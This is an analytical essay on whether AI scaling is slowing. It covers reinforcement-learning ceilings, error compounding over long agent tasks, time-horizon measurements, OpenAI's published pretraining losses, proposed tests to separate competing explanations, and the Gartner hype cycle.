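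Ord is mainly concerned about further scaling. In October 2025 he estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody could pay. The arithmetic is hard to dispute if the starting point was as small as he says, but he assumes that models will keep learning as little from each attempt as they do now. Developers can choose tasks that the model passes about half the time, or check intermediate steps as well as the final result. A better base model also passes more of the hard tasks, which makes its attempts more informative. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a larger model matched a smaller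 one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring how performance grows with this kind of training. They fitted the pass rate R on problems kept out of training with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91 per cent of its gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times. Any pass rate has to level off eventually because it can't exceed 100 per cent, so the important questions are how far below 100 per cent A lies, and why.

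The fitted curves predicted later results well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. This makes the ceiling more credible than the floors estimated for language, since the training went far enough for the curve to bend visibly. The ceiling is still an extrapolation for one kind of task.

Changing the training method also moved the ceiling. Developers usually generate a model's attempts with one program and adjust its parameters with another. Small differences in rounding cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to these mismatches. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic for the model's final step in both programs, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the formula for adjusting the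 model also raised it substantially. Other popular techniques, such as changing the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

Rounding errors accounted for at least 9 percentage points of the shortfall, but a developer who had seen only the first curve might have concluded that the model had learned all it could from its problems. If the answer key is correct, each problem has a definite answer, so the remaining gap to 100 per cent is not an entropy floor and must reflect a lack of knowledge, computation or a better way of learning.

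The limited number of problems could still be part of the explanation. The model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000, much as language models train repeatedly on scarce text. The curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, so the ceiling of 0.61 might not hold with ten times as many. Training the same model with the same recipe on a larger set would show how much the supply of problems matters. If the ceiling rose, reinforcement learning would also have a data shortage, though developers could relieve it by writing new problems and checking the answers by computer.

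## Whether smaller gains in loss mean smaller gains in ability

The floor, the exponent and the supply of text determine how well a model can predict, but its ability can improve by more or less than its loss suggests. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them matter little to any particular task. A model's loss falls by 0.01 nats if it predicts every token slightly better. It falls by the same amount if the model improves by 1 nat on one token in a hundred and stays the same on the rest. An improvement of 1 nat means the model gives the correct token 2.7 times the probability it did before. If the improved tokens are the answers to sums, the model has become much better at arithmetic, even though its overall loss has fallen by only 0.01 nats.

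Task length is another reason smaller gains in loss need not mean smaller gains in ability. Useful work often takes many steps, so a small change in how often each step fails can make a large difference to whether the whole task succeeds.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model completes each step of a task with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the longest task it can finish with probability s is

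H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | Steps with an even chance of success | Steps with a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | | 7 | 1 |
| 99 per cent | 9 points | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.9 points | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.09 points | 6,931 | 1,054 |

From each row to the next, the feasible task becomes about ten times as long, even though gains on a test of single steps have almost disappeared by the last row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

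For small error rates, the formula puts the task length at which a model has an even chance of success at about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, each doubling would require about 100 times as much compute. The length of tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, while training compute grew only about fivefold a year. Compounding alone therefore can't explain the trend. Errors must have fallen much faster than loss, or developers must have found other ways to make models reliable.

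### A task that is long but not hard

Sinha and colleagues tested models on length alone by giving them a dictionary that assigns each of its five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

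All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of less than 95.5 per cent per turn. Larger models got through more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further when they inserted mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. This happens probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more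 of them. The steps are therefore not independent, and a forecast based on accuracy at the first step will be too optimistic.

Length had almost no effect over 100 turns on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. This did not happen with Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up with Qwen3 models of the same sizes, found that inserting blocks of text harmed a counter the model kept in writing much more than the work within each step.

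Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing programs that simulate chains of events in three dimensions. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for 13-stage chains was about a fifth of its score for short ones, though the score fell less when the model worked through OpenAI's programming tool. The drop does not show that earlier stages made later ones harder, because if the score worked like a pass rate, 13 independent stages with an 88 per cent chance of success each would produce the same fall.

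Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing each stage of a task separately, using the results to predict how often an agent will finish the whole task, and comparing that prediction with the actual rate. Ten stages that each succeed 95 per cent of the time should give a 60 per cent chance of finishing. If an agent finishes only 40 per cent of the time, ordinary compounding of errors doesn't fully explain the failures, though the comparison can't identify the additional cause.

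### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (models that act through tools), measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

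The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, METR had measured a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. The model therefore predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across agents, 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, so the predicted factor of three was too small.

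The model fits people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. (Ord gives the expected figure as 6.25 per cent, which is correct for 6-hour tasks.) Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

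In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

chance of success = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, c sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The fitted values of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon is about 1,200 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds at a constant failure rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve, so Ord considers such horizons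 deeply uncertain.

The falling failure rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half have a 10 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After half an hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to 1.6 per cent, although the risk has not changed for any task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that when tasks vary in difficulty this way, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true value of 0.6 or higher.

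Running the same task more than once can narrow this down. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often, the rate probably rises during the task. Ruiqi Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's repeated runs. For the five best models in an earlier release of the data, the rate appeared to rise. In a later release, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten best models. It did not appear to rise for any of the ten when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

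The data can't confirm the assumptions behind these results, and the apparent rise may only mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a failure rate that increases during a task, as self-conditioning would predict. A constant failure rate is still a convenient approximation near the 50 per cent horizon, where there is the most data, but it is a poor basis for claims about highly reliable agents.

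Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to measuring difficulty in human time at all. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they argue that one could build two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and choose the tasks so that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. A failure rate per human minute therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent.

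### How long a model can pass for its source

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used information theory to relate a model's loss to the length of text needed to tell its writing from a person's. In their argument, which became known as the direct approach, a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge knows the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q, each token provides evidence equal to log(p/q). When a person wrote the text, this evidence averages the reducible loss per token, so the judge needs more text when the reducible loss is smaller.

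Starting from even odds, the number of tokens needed to reach confidence γ is approximately

n = s · (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / r

where r is the reducible loss in nats per token and s is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. At 90 per cent confidence, the terms in γ come to 1.76. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.247, so a perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to identify its writing, and a person who needed 50 times as much text would need about 360. A hundredfold increase in compute would double both figures.

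To last 10,000 tokens (about the length of a scientific paper) against the same person, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.009. Under the 2022 formula, reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, well beyond the limit of about 10^31 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for the technology of 2024. Barnett and Besiroglu treat such figures as upper bounds because a model can be competent without imitating people perfectly. A strong Go program, for example, may play unlike a person. Barnett and Besiroglu were also very unsure of s, which colleagues mostly guessed to be between 10 and 290.

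The argument assumes that if a judge can't tell a model from an expert, the model must be at least as competent. This is plausible if the judge can check everything. But a real judge reading a report of an experiment may be unable to repeat it, so a model could pass by matching the style and inventing plausible results. A proof's validity may also depend on a few tokens, which contribute little to a loss averaged over thousands. And a model that perfectly imitates a body of text will reproduce its authors' mistakes as often as they made them.

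The calculation also needs a reliable floor. A reader who commented on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the approach, objected that the fitted floor need not be the entropy of text. If it also includes error from the model's design, a judge could use that error to identify the model's text no matter how much compute the developer used. With an error of 0.05 nats per token, a perfect judge would need only about 35 tokens.

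### Predicting test results from loss

In real models, loss predicts some results very well. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used small models to predict larger models' average error rate over a set of tests. The prediction was within 0.05 per cent of the measured value for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and within 3.6 per cent for a smaller model trained on far more text. Error rates on individual tests were much harder to predict.

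Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tests from that study. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 include tests where results were noisy, showed no trend or got worse, but also tests that improved suddenly, so not all of them are cases where lower loss failed to help. A flat result can also mean that the models' losses were too similar. In one collection of models, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend, but one appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

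The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The models trained on RedPajama did better when matched by loss on C4, but worse when matched by loss on computer code. Loss is a better guide when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result in which models trained on the same data had about equal ability at equal loss, despite differences in size, design and even the way they split text into tokens.

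Some of the irregularity comes from how tests award marks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent as accuracy per token rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, better scoring rules remove some irregularities but not all of them.

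Sudden rises in accuracy are hard to forecast. A common method predicts a larger model's loss from its compute, then its accuracy from its loss. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), this method predicted accuracy close to zero and was wrong by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding results from stronger models can show where accuracy starts to rise, but it rises so steeply there that a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises this kind of forecast for assuming that average loss is enough to predict results on every test, and proposes also using the losses on individual tokens.

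In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got better forecasts of accuracy by predicting it directly from compute, without using loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in compute on several popular tests. If each hundredfold increase in compute halved that logarithm, accuracy would rise from 50 per cent to 71, then 84, then 92 per cent. The gains in percentage points shrink, but by the formula for H, the number of such questions that the model could answer correctly in a row doubles each time.

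In other kinds of model, lower prediction error has sometimes accompanied worse results. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model that predicts how a simulated environment will change and uses the predictions to plan. On the longer tasks, the version with the largest error succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the most accurate version, with a seventh of the error, succeeded 26 per cent. But the paper tested only three versions, and the least accurate one was also given fewer past images, which may explain the difference.

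### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Longer reasoning can improve ability without changing the base model's loss. In another version of their task, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the total. DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a few words when it answered directly, while R1, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, could handle more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. They would have scored almost the same on a test of single steps, at 99.99 and 99.95 per cent.

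Adding up numbers is an easy case, because an ordinary program could do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary for long practical work but not sufficient. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting mistakes. If a program catches nine errors in ten and the model then gets those steps right, accuracy per step rises from 99 per cent to about 99.9 per cent, and the same model can complete tasks ten times as long.

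More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between ways of continuing a long piece of work when the consequences appear only later. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest on the questions they most often got wrong, probably because the evidence needed to answer them did not yet exist.

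## What frontier models showed from 2023 to 2026, and which measurements are missing

Until late 2026, outsiders could compare loss with ability only in small or openly available models, because the leading developers mostly didn't publish the losses of their base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to one still in internal use. Loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell steeply. These figures are the best public evidence on whether the slowdown in pretraining was a limit, but they don't include the compute used to train each model, so the cause of the plateau is still unclear.

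### The losses OpenAI published

OpenAI tests its base models on code from its own codebase. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test set is a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. The table gives the main values, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 that Jared Kaplan used in his comparison with Anthropic's index. The third column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token. (It is e^−loss, a geometric average.)

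| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40 per cent | |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42 per cent | |
| MAI-2, from Microsoft | 0.819 | 44 per cent | |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47 per cent | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
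| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Further transformative abilities, not yet identified |

As thezvi reads the chart, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, the improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was roughly level with GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, and the internal model's loss was lower still.

A rise from 40 to 47 per cent compounds over a passage. For a function of 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 typically assigns the actual code about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

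OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training only draws them out. If he is right, new abilities should emerge as loss falls. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point when the chart came out. The table's last column therefore describes abilities after the fact, and its final row names no ability that anyone could check for.

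Pachocki's account is also hard to refute. He can explain why GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities by saying that the abilities were latent until OpenAI learned to train models to reason. The same explanation would fit any ability later found in any model. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results came after loss fell to 0.76, but questions how much the lower loss contributed, since so much else was improving at the same time. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities partly to reinforcement learning.

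Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, soon announced that the base model of MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The losses are directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman called this access a special case. Anthropic had not published its losses by the end of November, and thezvi urged it to do so. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and securities law may have made disclosure risky until at least 14 December.

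### Whether the plateau is an artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, which could plausibly have happened in several ways. The small test set is probably the least important of these. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. If the difference between two models' loss varied by about 1 nat from token to token, and the tokens were independent, a test of 100,000 tokens would measure the average difference to within about 0.003. Chance alone would then be very unlikely to produce a fall of 0.15.

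A small set of code from one company could still be unrepresentative. Pachocki points out that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. The same problem might affect the 2026 fall in loss, though less strongly. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, loss on code would fall even if the models got no better at predicting medical or historical writing. Raschka expects some future gains from pretraining to come from decisions about how much code to include. And if OpenAI's models wrote part of the test code, newer models may predict it well partly because they resemble the models that wrote it.

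The losses in the early part of the curve also may not be comparable with each other. thezvi notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and GPT-4o a newer one, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokens were 5 per cent longer on average, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement. The tokenizer change could therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

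The comparison also assumes that each model had the same amount of earlier code as context, because more context lowers the loss. Even with all of this held constant, loss measures how closely a model's predictions match what people wrote. Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. If programmers often make a certain mistake, a model that predicts the mistake can have a lower loss than one that predicts the correct code.

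### How much progress the fall represents

The amount of progress in the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor, which is unknown. The next table gives estimates of how much more compute GPT-4's designers would have needed to reach 0.76 with their own methods. The estimates use the rate from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

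| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 per cent | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 37 per cent | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 48 per cent | 81 times |
| 0.7 | 71 per cent | 4,100 times |

These figures are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues worked mainly with general text and the rate for code may differ. The range may also be too wide. Fitting a lower floor to the same losses usually gives a slower approach to that floor, so the true figure for a floor of 0.3 is probably above 7.

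If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, it would have increased about 280 times between GPT-4's release and the autumn of 2026. Even before allowing for better algorithms, a fall to 0.76 would then be worse than the formula predicts if the floor is 0.5 and better if it is 0.7. The steepest part of the curve could therefore still be below the trend a scaling law predicts.

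Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, and this is probably the most important missing measurement. A fall plotted against time may reflect a larger budget, a better method or renewed spending on pretraining after a pause. OpenAI has not said how much research and compute each contributed. It attributes a smaller part of the acceleration to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

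The rate of further progress will soon provide some evidence. At the pace that Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, loss would take between five and six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where OpenAI expects new abilities. At the earlier pace, it would take over three years. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which should make loss fall even faster.

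### Ability during the plateau

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 tests of AI ability into one score. It links tests of different difficulty through the models that took more than one of them. For example, if weak and average models took an easy test, and average and strong models took a hard one, the average models' scores on both can be used to compare the tests' difficulty. The index can therefore keep rising after the best models have reached full marks on the easy test.

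GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 about 150, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, so the 16 points between them must have come mostly from other improvements, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 167.

The index did not rise much faster when loss began to fall faster. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and about 14 points a year in data from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Over the same period, OpenAI's loss went from barely falling to falling seven times as fast.

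One possibility is that each further gain from reinforcement learning was becoming more expensive, and that better pretraining made up for it. Another is that the index follows the best model from any company, and some of OpenAI's competitors may have improved their pretraining earlier. A third is that a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests the index combines, so a steady rise in points could correspond to a slowing or accelerating rise in what people can do with the models.

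Scores also depend on how a model is tested. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, using a programming tool, scored 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's own evaluation gave 11 per cent. If an index mixed developers' figures with independent ones, a more helpful set-up could look like a better model.

METR's 50 per cent horizons grew even more during the plateau. In its January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about sixty times as long. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, too little to change the comparison much.

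METR's tasks became too short at about the time OpenAI's loss began to fall. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its results therefore can't show whether the lower losses of 2026 made agents better at long tasks.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of METR's problems, in which a programmer writes software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Marcus and Davis praise the care that went into the original 107 problems, even though they reject human time as a measure of difficulty. The problems were about programming and software engineering, so a longer horizon might not carry over to other jobs.

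Some observers saw no acceleration. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argued in September that impressive scores were bringing sharply diminishing returns in real research and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. OpenAI's losses, published two months later, show an acceleration in one important input, but they don't contradict Naam's estimate because OpenAI attributes only a small part of that acceleration to automation. Naam also asked for better data and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

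### What the end of the plateau says about its cause

If OpenAI tested its models consistently, the entropy of this code, which sets the floor on loss, is at most 0.76, because a model has reached that loss. The plateau at about 0.90 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was therefore at least 0.14 above the floor, so the entropy of the code did not cause it.

If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, it should have removed 29 per cent of the reducible loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Loss actually fell from 0.904 to 0.876, and that drop of 0.028 is 29 per cent of the reducible loss only if the floor is about 0.81. Someone who trusted the formula in 2025 could have concluded that OpenAI's models were close to the floor, but a later model went well below 0.81. Either GPT-4.5 used less than ten times the compute, or loss on code falls more slowly than the formula implies,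 or something went wrong in training.

The end of the plateau is weaker evidence against a data shortage. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet text, as Dean Ball recounts in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, replied that Sutskever had said only that pretraining "as we know it" was ending. The supply of human text can't have grown much in early 2026, so a fixed stock of text did not by itself prevent further progress. But the shortage could have been real, and the fall could have come from OpenAI repeating its text more effectively, generating new text or buying access to private collections.

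The published losses support the engineering explanation most, mainly because of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had a base model with a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, yet the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. OpenAI would have had a reason to accept a higher loss if its best predictor was too expensive to serve, especially if reinforcement learning could make a cheaper model more useful. Reaching the limit of its data would have given it no such reason. At least part of the plateau therefore came from which models OpenAI chose to develop, since its researchers already knew how to get a lower loss.

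The timing also fits the hardware explanation, since OpenAI was expected to get enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks in 2026. But this is weak evidence, because several other things could have changed at about the same time, including the training data, model design and the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The published losses would look the same whichever of them mattered most.

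Microsoft's result is weak evidence that OpenAI did more than repair a fault in its own training runs, since such a repair would give no particular reason for another company to reach 0.819 as well. But Microsoft is one of OpenAI's closest partners, and a single loss without the compute used to reach it can't show whether the two companies improved for the same reason.

The fall in loss weakens the critics' case against training models to predict text, but doesn't refute it. Such models still had much room to improve in 2025, and loss, the usual measure of progress, has fallen quickly since. However, OpenAI credits research as well as compute, so its methods may have changed substantially. Without losses at several amounts of compute, nobody outside the company can tell whether the research lowered the scaling curve or made it steeper. Loss on a fixed body of code also doesn't show whether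 models can solve unfamiliar problems, where critics say they fail.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The cheapest useful test would measure how well every developer's base models predict the same newly written text. An independent organisation could commission the text after the models finished training and keep it private, so that no model had seen it. The text should include both ordinary prose and code, to show whether a developer improved prediction in general or only added more code to its training data. Each model should get the same amount of context.

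Reporting loss in bits per byte, as Suleyman suggests, would make models with different tokenizers comparable. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.82 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The first has the lower loss per token, but the second is the better predictor because its loss is 0.289 bits per byte, compared with 0.296 for the first.

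Developers would also have to disclose each model's pretraining compute, at least to whoever ran the test. They might do so confidentially, since Microsoft and OpenAI have already shown that competitors can share a test set. The table lists what each explanation predicts for this test and four others.

| Test | If information sets the limit | If engineering caused the slowdown | If the method sets the limit |
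|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute, in bits per byte on new text | Every developer's curve flattens near the same level, and new techniques stop helping | Sound runs stay on the curve, and poor results coincide with faults or shortages | Loss keeps falling on familiar kinds of text but much less on unfamiliar ones |
| Different architectures trained on the same text at several scales | All approach one floor, and no design beats the best exponent | Differences shrink once researchers tune each design equally well | At least one new design has a clearly higher exponent |
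| One bottleneck removed, with everything else unchanged | Little improvement | Loss falls to the level that the developer predicted | Loss returns to the old curve, which is no steeper |
| More computation spent on a fixed body of text | Gains run out at about the same loss for every method | Gains continue until compute or memory runs short | A better learner gets much more from the same text |
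| The same reinforcement learning given to base models with different losses | Ability levels off as loss approaches the floor | Ability keeps improving as loss falls | Checkable tasks improve, but unfamiliar ones improve much less |

In the second test, the exponents would be more informative than the floor. If the floor is the entropy of the text, everyone should expect good designs to approach it eventually, so a shared floor would not settle the question. But if a new design approached the same floor faster, that would show the text had not fixed the old rate. Researchers could begin with small models, but they would need to test a wide range of scales, because curves with very different floors can look alike over a narrow range.

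The third test requires a prediction made in advance. Suppose a developer's scaling curve predicts 0.300 bits per byte for a large run, the finished model scores 0.315, and engineers suspect a fault in the training schedule. They could retrain the model with the same data and compute, changing only the schedule. A result of 0.300 would support their diagnosis, while another 0.315 would count against it. To save money, a developer would probably run this test on a smaller model that showed the same fault.

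OpenAI could run the last test with base models it already has. It could give GPT-4o's base model, which has a loss of 0.904, the same reinforcement learning as the model with a loss of 0.76, then test both on new problems in several fields. If the older model scored nearly as well as the newer one, most of the progress since 2024 would have come from training after pretraining. If it scored far lower, Pachocki would have much stronger evidence that lower loss brings new abilities.

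## How hype cycles shape judgments about limits

Commentators have lacked the measurements that could separate these explanations, so they have judged scaling largely by rumours, product launches and share prices. Their verdicts have often followed the public mood. The best-known account of how that mood changes is the hype cycle, which Gartner, a technology advisory firm, first published in 1995.

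### The hype cycle and its accuracy

In Gartner's hype cycle, something triggers interest in a new technology and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Early users then complain, and expectations sink into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and settle on a "plateau of productivity" when it becomes mainstream. Gartner estimates that this often takes three to five years and accepts that some technologies drop out along the way. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, by Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn (2003), offered the cycle as a way to separate hype from reality and help companies decide when to adopt something new.

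*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) identified two theories behind the hype cycle. One describes how expectations rise and fall. The other is the technology S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Expectations and performance can move independently, so expectations may be low while a technology is improving fast. A loss of enthusiasm for AI is therefore no evidence that scaling has reached a limit.

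The model doesn't describe enthusiasm very well either. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found "incongruences". Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He notes that speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "Not that well." According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his conclusions, nobody noticed some major technologies even as they became mainstream, and many others died. Gerard, a critic of the model, points out that smartphones first appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak.

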